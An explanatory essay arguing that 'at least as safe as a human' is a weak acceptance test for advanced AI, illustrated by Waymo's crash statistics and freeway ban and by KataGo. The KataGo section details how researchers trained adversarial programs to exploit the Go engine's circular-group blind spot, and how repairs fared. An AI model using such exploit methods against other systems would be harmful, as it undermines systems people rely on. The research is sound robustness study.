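# Why "at least as safe as a human" stops working as a test for AI that exceeds human ability

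## What a comparison with humans measures, and what it takes for granted

An acceptance criterion is the condition a system must meet before the people responsible for it judge its remaining risk tolerable and allow its use. Engineers need one because no complex machine is free of risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) sets out the definitions common in technical standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk. Some risk, called residual risk, remains after all safeguards are in place, so someone has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

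Under a human-parity criterion, a system is acceptable if it causes no more harm, or makes no more errors, than humans doing the same task. Transport engineers have names for two versions. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Positive risk balance, the version common in automated driving, requires a system to cause less harm overall than human drivers would. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, count that harm in injuries and deaths. Read literally, only GAMAB allows a tie, but the terms are used loosely. For example, draft UN wording from 2020, which Ciuffo quotes in a presentation, equated "equal or safer performance than a human driver" with a "neutral or positive risk balance".

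The law has adopted the comparison with humans most fully for driving. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that the state may license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and that if they meet this condition, unavoidable residual risk does not prevent licensing. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "careful and competent" driver as its standard, and the EU's approval rules define unreasonable risk by comparison with a competently and carefully driven car.

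Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that AI researchers have a similar convention of calling a problem solved once the best system working alone beats a human baseline. They dislike this convention because it steers developers towards replacing people. They would rather measure how well people and AI work together, though they accept that a self-driving car needs testing on its own. A benchmark score measures ability and was never meant as a safety rule. But it is easy to infer that a system that is better than the experts is safe to use instead of them, and this inference is the human-parity criterion.

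### The criterion as a formula

Write *h* for the harm done per unit of work, whether the unit is a kilometre, a patient or a task. The criterion is then

*h*(AI) ≤ *h*(human)

with a strict "less than" for positive risk balance.

Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how to estimate the left-hand side for a car. Analysts sort the situations a car may meet into scenarios and use recorded traffic to estimate how often each one comes up. Simulations then give the probability of a crash in that scenario and how badly it would hurt people. The risk is the sum over all scenarios:

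risk = sum of (exposure × crash probability × severity)

An overall comparison with humans can hide a large increase in danger to one group, because better results elsewhere offset it. The University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), a blog post by Simon Burton of the car-parts maker Bosch, gives the standard example of an automated car that is unusually likely to misclassify, and so hit, highway construction workers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that encounters with road workers account for one thousandth of the harm that human drivers cause. A new system causes ten times as much harm as humans in those encounters and half as much everywhere else. Its total is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 10, or about 51% of the human total, so it passes the test even though road workers are in ten times the danger. Burton doubts that a court or the public would accept such a car. RoSPA, a British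 accident-prevention charity, likewise told the government that comparison with human drivers gives useful context but that aggregates can mask important differences.

The human side of the comparison is no more settled, because someone has to choose which human to use. The Law Commissions, the UK bodies that reviewed the subject, proposed three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, with the car required to be safer overall. Everyone who replied agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, chooses the careful and competent driver. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and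 distracted drivers. But when the department asked for a definition, no clear one emerged. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a working paper on the UN regulation, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is, and does not presume that any one approach is better than another.

In medicine, the choice of human baseline can greatly change the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI system that correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of a set of published hospital cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were unusually hard, the physicians were generalists, and the study did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. A patient would more likely want to know how the system compares with relevant specialists who can do both.

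### What comes with the comparison

Even if all the measurement problems were solved, the comparison with humans would still depend on four conditions that nobody writes into the rule, because they already hold for human workers.

A regulator who sets the limit at *h*(human) never has to name an acceptable number of deaths, because society already tolerates that level of harm. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is the existing legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely. Op den Camp and de Gelder report that road authorities want an assessment they can explain to politicians and the public, and "as safe as a careful driver" is easy to explain.

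The tolerance may not carry over to machines. A proposal in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* conference preview reports that GAMAB, positive risk balance and the other known criteria are all inconsistent with the incident statistics of mature safety-critical car systems. It proposes a target of "effectively no fleet incidents" instead, which suggests that the existing criteria allow more incidents than those systems have. Governments don't treat the human level as good enough either. Britain, for example, wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on its roads by 2035. Burton's post contrasts the comparison with humans with a safety engineering principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a maker to keep reducing risk until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. He argues that beating the average driver may not be enough if ordinary good engineering can do much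 better.

As systems improve, the comparison can miss larger declines in safety. If a self-driving car causes a tenth of the harm human drivers cause, a software update could make it five times more dangerous and it would still pass, because it would cause half as much harm as they do.

Human drivers fail in familiar ways, such as driving tired or drunk, looking at their phones, or misjudging a gap. Roads, licences, insurance and policing all developed around those failures. A driving examiner can watch a candidate for under an hour and infer a lot about abilities the test didn't cover, because in humans these skills come together. Nobody expects a person who parks well and obeys the signs to mistake a road worker for empty road. There is much less reason to make the same inference about a machine.

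Britain's Department for Transport acknowledges that automated vehicles differ from humans and may introduce different risks, especially in mixed traffic. It proposes to test how they control the vehicle, react to hazards, follow traffic rules, interact with other road users and adapt to conditions. Yet these behaviours come mostly from what people said about good human drivers, and the agency that runs driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The department adds two principles specific to these vehicles, one on staying within the limits of their authorisation and one on suiting the territory where they drive. The German commission had gone further in 2017. Alongside the positive balance of risks, it set a condition that involves no comparison with humans, and that a fleet could fail despite an excellent average safety record. Under that condition, attacks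 on the software, or the system's innate weaknesses, must not do so much harm as to "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport".

**Limits on speed and scale.** The formula compares rates of harm, but the total harm to society is the rate multiplied by the amount of work. This difference seldom matters much with human workers, because the amount of work can grow only as fast as employers can find and train people, a limit that doesn't apply to software.

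| | Error rate | Tasks a year | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| AI doing the same work | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| AI doing a hundred times the work | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |

The AI makes a tenth as many errors per task as humans in both rows. If it only takes over the existing million tasks, total errors fall by 90% and the human-parity criterion works, but if the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, total errors rise tenfold. The total rises whenever the volume of work grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls, and the criterion *h*(AI) ≤ *h*(human) doesn't include volume.

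A hundredfold growth in volume would fit the widely repeated claim that AI models complete professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people. Margondai and colleagues discount that claim because it counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the work of specifying the task and checking the result. People who skip the checking get closer to the full hundredfold gain, but they are more likely to miss errors.

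The extra 99 million tasks in the table presumably helped people, and if each was worth its small risk to the person who asked for it, doing more of them is better despite the higher error count. This argument works for a patient who would otherwise have seen no doctor, but it works badly when the harm falls on bystanders or when errors accumulate faster than courts, hospitals or maintainers can correct them. The British Act partly addresses this problem with a second condition, that road safety in Great Britain must be better with the automated vehicles than it would otherwise be. That is closer to a condition on totals than on rates.

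Human errors are also spread across many people. One driver's bad habit can cause only one crash at a time, while a fault in a program is present in every copy of it.

**The comparison needs people who can judge what counts as an error.** For cars this is still manageable. Op den Camp and de Gelder point to a method in which expert assessors judge how well a human drives, and researchers turn those judgments into numerical ranges for acceptable driving. So far the method has a proof of concept for following distance on a highway. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches assume that the assessor or examiner can see at least as much as the driver.

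When the British government asked what driving better than "careful and competent" would look like, many respondents just described careful and competent driving. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The department, which also feared delaying the safety benefits, kept the human standard. That may be sensible for driving, where people don't need expertise to recognise a crash. But the episode is a bad sign for fields where the only evidence of an error is that an expert notices it.

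### What "exceeding human ability" means

"At least as safe as a human" can mean at least three things. A system may make fewer errors than skilled people on average, over the usual range of inputs. It may outperform the best human. Or it may do at least as well as a competent human on every input. The test requires only a better average, but people who find the word "superhuman" reassuring often assume the system does at least as well as a competent human on every input.

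Chess programs kept making mistakes that humans could recognize for about ten years after they surpassed every human player. The best programs could beat any human by about 2006, but a human adviser could still improve on a program's play until roughly 2016.

Even the average depends on test conditions, such as the time allowed. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison in Stanford's 2025 AI Index on AI research-engineering tasks. The top AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts with two hours to work, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

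With those cautions, AI has passed expert baselines quickly. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions released in late 2023. Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields scored 65% on it, or 74% after excluding mistakes they recognised as their own, and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models had passed the experts. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024 with 28 of 42 points, but they needed experts to translate the problems into formal language and took days of computing. In 2025 another Google DeepMind system scored 35, a certified gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Margondai and colleagues give less weight to most other headline results, because the companies that made the systems reported the scores themselves.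 They still find that when AI has caught up with experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below them to level or better in one to two years.

Rules develop more slowly. Britain passed its Act in 2024, and in June 2026 the government was still consulting on what the Act's human standard meant.

People who write about AI risk have long argued that "human level" is only a proxy for whether a system can do something specific and consequential, such as speed up AI research, break into computer networks well enough to gain leverage over the people running the system, or take over most of the paid work in an economy. A system won't necessarily gain any of these abilities at the moment it matches humans across the board. AI systems have uneven abilities, and a great strength can make up for a weakness, as deep search made up for weaker judgement in the early champion chess computers. So a system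 may become dangerous while it is still worse than people at many things, and the lack of some human ability is reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability. The proxy also gets worse as a system nears the threshold, because the unevenness then decides the outcome. "Human level" can also overstate a system's effect, since a single system that only matched one human researcher would speed up research by about one researcher. The term is still useful shorthand because everybody roughly understands it.

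The proxy is tolerable for a robotaxi because the task is fixed and millions of humans do it. General-purpose AI can perform a wide range of tasks and has no such human counterpart. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that most AI risk-management standards predate these models and address narrow systems. It also describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Calculating a harm rate per task requires a list of tasks, which nobody can write in advance for general-purpose AI. Some developers instead use marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline such as the world without it. This at least does not require finding a human who does the same job.

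## Waymo's robotaxis: fewer crashes than human drivers, and still barred from California's freeways

The comparison with humans should work best for robotaxis, partly because police keep records of human drivers' crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is the only US operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and by the company's count they injure people far less often than human drivers do. Yet on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

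Waymo's crash record doesn't contradict the freeway ban, because the record covers city streets and the ban came after Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says its cars have not yet hit anyone in those lanes.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo publishes a tally of its crashes beside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. These counts follow from its percentages, with rounding:

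| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo column comes from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

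Waymo's researchers calculate the human column from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so they weight each district by its share of Waymo's own driving. In the "any injury" row, they also correct for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police, so they divide the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without that correction, the cars' rate would still be about three quarters below the human rate. The other two rows use uncorrected police counts, which probably make human drivers look safer than they are.

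The comparison also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed cars. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed cars, or one crashed car per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody has the same rate of one per 100. Comparing that with one crash per 200 miles would wrongly make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous. Waymo counts crashed cars for both its robotaxis and human drivers.

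Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, and the company releases the data so that others can repeat the calculations. The evidence still has gaps. The traffic estimates don't distinguish day from night, for instance, although crashes are more frequent late at night. And deaths are so rare that Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer of them.

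A more serious objection is that the human crash rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. In its own testing, Waymo also uses a tougher standard, a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the danger. It can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and fully attentive. The age of the vehicles explains little of Waymo's advantage, even though newer cars tend to have better safety features. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

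Waymo's tally is reassuring about several groups whose risk an overall average could hide. Injury crashes are 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. The tally has no separate figure for highway construction workers, the group in Simon Burton's example, and could hardly include one because the comparison leaves out freeways.

### An outside check

In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) ran their own comparison of robotaxi and human crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Waymo had raised the human figures to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and his co-authors instead excluded robotaxi crashes too minor for a person to report.

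The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of those because a person was driving, the car was off the public road, or the event wasn't really a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on the car. Two more had no usable description, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, or 22%. In 64 of these, the car was a Waymo with no human driver.

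Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, nearly the same as the 82% that Waymo itself reported, although the two teams handled unreported crashes differently. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and one fewer would have made the rate 48% lower.

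The injury rate is low partly because nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That can't fully explain it, because airbags fire in empty cars too, and on Waymo's figures airbag crashes are as far below the human rate as injury crashes are.

The check is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. US operators must report crashes but not how far they drive. The authors found 41 driverless crashes worth reporting for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but could not say whether that was a lot. They also call their method unsustainable, because someone has to read every description and the fleets keep growing. The institute's president, David Harkey, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of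 a large-scale expansion.

Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo argues that people should look at the rate, and that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That calculation is wrong, because if the cars crash a fifth as often as people, they could drive five miles for every human mile they replaced before total crashes rose. But a trip that nobody would otherwise have taken replaces no human driving, so it adds a little risk however safe the car is.

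Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe". Waymo, the company with the best claim to have passed the human-parity criterion, does not treat passing it as enough either. It says the comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it decides this before release, through a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe).

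### What regulators acted on

A software update in August 2025 made Waymo's cars worse at waiting for school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on too early. Waymo explained this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the problem did not appear in the cars' crash record.

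The fix, which Waymo finished installing in mid-November 2025, seems not to have worked well. The Austin school district complained that a Waymo drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the violations it is investigating happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

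On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped sending cars to faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this one event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The freeway problem developed over the same spring. In six events on 11 and 19 April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Then on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after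 construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in another May incident, said he told his fiancée they were going to die when the car sped up despite construction signs and lights, with police in the distance.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

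By November, Waymos were entering closed lanes again, with three driving into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV issued its order on 11 November, noting that the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in all its US markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, but kept operating on city streets.

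On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand, and involves a Waymo that followed an officer's directions and was in a collision after the officer was temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had already finished updating the cars for that fault on 6 November. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

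### Why the crash record did not change

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so the crash tally does not include them. The tally also excludes freeways, as does the IIHS study, which ends in 2024, before Waymo's driverless cars used freeways. Both comparisons would be the same even if the cars had entered a thousand closed lanes without hitting anything.

The count could also miss some harm. To match police records, Waymo leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its own car. If a robotaxi in a closed lane made a lorry swerve into a barrier, the crash would not be counted. The rule makes the comparison fair, because police records treat human drivers the same way, but the resulting count is a poor measure of how dangerous it is to drive through a construction site.

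Waymo plans to report on freeways separately once it has driven enough miles there. This would fill an obvious gap, but the closed-lane fault would still affect the crash rate only after a car had hit something.

Applying the human-parity criterion to the behaviour itself would require comparing how often Waymos and people enter closed lanes. People certainly do it sometimes, but the police records behind the crash comparisons cover only crashes, so they can't show how often people enter closed lanes without crashing.

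Waymo's safety board looked at some figures on how human drivers behave around school buses before it decided to go ahead with the 2025 recall. NHTSA's published report has no numbers for either Waymo's cars or human drivers, so an outsider can't tell which did better. The comparison had no visible effect on the decision. A US recall report has to describe the defect and the risk it creates, and has no field for how often humans make the same mistake.

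### Warnings or minor faults?

These were arguably minor faults in a safer system. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, the known incursions are few, and nobody was hurt in them. A robotaxi also still monitors the road when it is in the wrong lane. Waymo pointed out in the school-bus filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses. A driver who enters a closed lane because he is drunk or looking at his phone is much less likely to notice a worker in front of him.

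But the lack of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The recall report that Waymo submitted in July 2026 and the DMV's account describe at least 16 incursions into construction zones: six in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. If each had a one in twenty chance of ending in a collision, all 16 would pass without one about 44% of the time. Even at one in six, this would happen about 5% of the time. These calculations assume the incursions were independent, but several cars made the same mistake at the same place on the same day. The lack of collisions is therefore even less informative, and is consistent with either a very small risk or an unacceptable one.

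Waymo changed its operations after Phoenix, and a month later seven cars drove between the cones in the Bay Area. It updated the software in June, and in November three more entered the closure near Burlingame. Each time, the company had been confident enough in its fix to put the cars back on freeways. A single incursion might be bad luck, but recurrence after two rounds of fixes suggests that Waymo did not understand the fault as well as it thought. A developer's understanding of its system's faults is a large part of the case for trusting that system in untested situations.

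In the hand-signal recall, the car also had trouble with people who were temporarily overriding the normal traffic rules, and this time there was a collision. Most drivers who lose sight of a police officer behind a passing truck would assume the officer is still there.

So these look like warnings. It is uncertain how serious a harm they warned of, but construction workers are on foot, close to the lane, and rely on drivers to respect the cones. Burton's example is now easy to imagine. Waymo could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be a new danger to this one group.

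### The cost of waiting

The best argument for accepting a system once it beats human drivers is that people will keep causing crashes while we wait for a better one. Kalra and Groves, of the RAND Corporation, made this argument in 2017. They used a model to compare the options and found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

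Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country. Suppose also that a fleet that is 10% safer could take over all the driving today, and one that is 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Deploying the first fleet now would save 100 lives a year, or 1,000 by the time the better one arrives. The country could still switch to the better fleet then, so starting early looks like pure gain.

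This also addresses an unfairness in how people judge machines. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, objects in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point, because a death in an ordinary crash that a robotaxi would have avoided is as great a loss as a death caused by a robotaxi, yet it gets far less attention.

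The main weakness is the assumption that deploying early doesn't delay the better system. In the example, the better fleet saves 800 more lives a year than the early one. If a notorious crash causes a backlash that sets it back by more than 15 months, deploying early has cost lives overall. This has partly happened already. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company that leaves a known fault in place because its average is good is taking a risk with everyone else's future safety benefits too. (Backlash can be irrational, of course, but the people who die during the delay are no better off for that.)

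Waymo's cars are well past the 10% case on city streets. They have avoided about 55 serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. If a regulator banned them from those streets until they were flawless, it could expect roughly one extra serious-injury crash for every five million miles that went back to human drivers. That is a strong reason not to impose such a ban, and it depends on comparing the cars with human drivers.

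The argument is much weaker for freeways. Nobody has published a crash comparison for Waymo there, so the reduction in crashes that would justify tolerating the fault is a guess. There may also be fewer crashes to prevent, since freeways accounted for only 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied.

It also doesn't justify leaving a fault alone when the company can fix it fairly quickly. Kalra and Groves were comparing a flawed system now with a better one years away. Waymo restricted its freeway driving on 19 May and was returning to freeways by 25 June, about five weeks later, and its cars kept serving city streets in the meantime. Repairs usually cause this kind of delay, which is short and limited to the conditions where the fault matters. The DMV's order likewise stopped only the driving for which the evidence had turned bad, and let Waymo continue the driving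 for which there is good evidence.

The order will still lead some passengers to switch to a human driver for the whole trip, including the city streets where Waymo is much safer. And this ban could last longer than five weeks, because the easy fixes have apparently failed. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The conditions reported in the press don't include a number. Supporters of parity can fairly complain that a requirement without a number may gradually become a demand for perfection. A limit on how many times the cars enter closed lanes per million freeway miles would prevent that. The DMV could base the limit on the danger to workers, without first finding out how often human drivers do the same.

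## KataGo: a Go program stronger than any human that loses to a simple trick

People sometimes drive into closed lanes, as Waymo's cars have, but no competent Go player shares the fault found in KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game. KataGo easily beats the best humans, yet in 2022 researchers built a program that beat it almost every time, even though most amateurs could beat that program.

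### How KataGo became superhuman

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The opponent captures the whole group by filling the last empty point next to it.

KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, a search procedure uses both to explore how the game might continue. The network then trains to match what the search found, so it improves and produces better games to learn from.

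Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that with no search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that beyond 128 visits it plays better than any human. At 512 visits, the paper's ratings imply that the world's top player would win fewer than one game in 40.

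People still can't beat KataGo on even terms by playing well. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The head start was worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose it because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

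### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Wang and colleagues trained a second program whose only goal was to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network, but it had no access to the network's inner workings. An untrained program would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started the attacker against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

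The first attacker found a cheap trick. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. (The rule created a new weakness, because KataGo now had to keep playing in some positions where it should have passed.)

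They then repeated the training against the patched program. The new attacker also beat the ordinary, unpatched KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human strength. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

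The attacker ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, after playing more than 2,300 games on a public server. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. The results are circular because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the attacker.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program, and the attacker was still predicting its opponent's moves as if the opponent were KataGo.

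Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several top programs.

### The circular-group blunder

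The attacker, playing White, begins by placing a small clump of stones where KataGo, playing Black, is strong. KataGo surrounds the clump, and its stones join up into a ring. The clump looks dead, so KataGo plays elsewhere. White then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, leaving it with fewer and fewer adjacent empty points. KataGo could still save the ring, most simply by capturing the clump, but it keeps playing elsewhere. White fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

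In one game the researchers analysed closely, the encirclement took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have escaped until move 189. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

A competent human would avoid this by counting the empty points the group has left, which works the same way whether the stones form a line or a ring. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months or less might find the moves that save the group.

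KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information about empty points from stone to stone and can't detect when it has gone all the way round a ring of stones. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits one of the team's experiments, in which changing a single stone broke the ring but left the real state of the game almost the same. The evaluations of many versions of KataGo changed dramatically.

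More search helps KataGo resist the trick, but not enough to protect it fully. The researchers took five positions from games KataGo lost, each at a point where it still had a last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits of search per position.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, after spending hours adding examples by hand, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games when KataGo searched before moving. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring. They stopped there because of a conference deadline. They roughly estimated that winning more than 90% would have taken over four times the computing of the original attack, so the repair had at least made KataGo harder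 to attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested three defences. The first was Wu's continuing training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to test whether KataGo's older type of network was to blame. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version, including the two from the earlier paper.

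| Version attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | not reported |
| KataGo, May 2023, 5 months of ring training | 47% | not reported |
| KataGo, December 2023, 1 year of ring training | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, 1.4 years of ring training | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
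| New transformer program | not reported | 78% |

The network with the most ring training was not the hardest to beat, but the rows aren't a clean comparison because the attackers differed. The attacker that beat this network had used 9% as much computing as the network had.

All the attacks in the table use rings. The rings differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside, but the differences hardly matter to a human, because the same defence works against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on and then lost to others.

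Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions where KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then needed to capture one back, but couldn't because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues did find that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, if someone can find a way to generate them with less computing.

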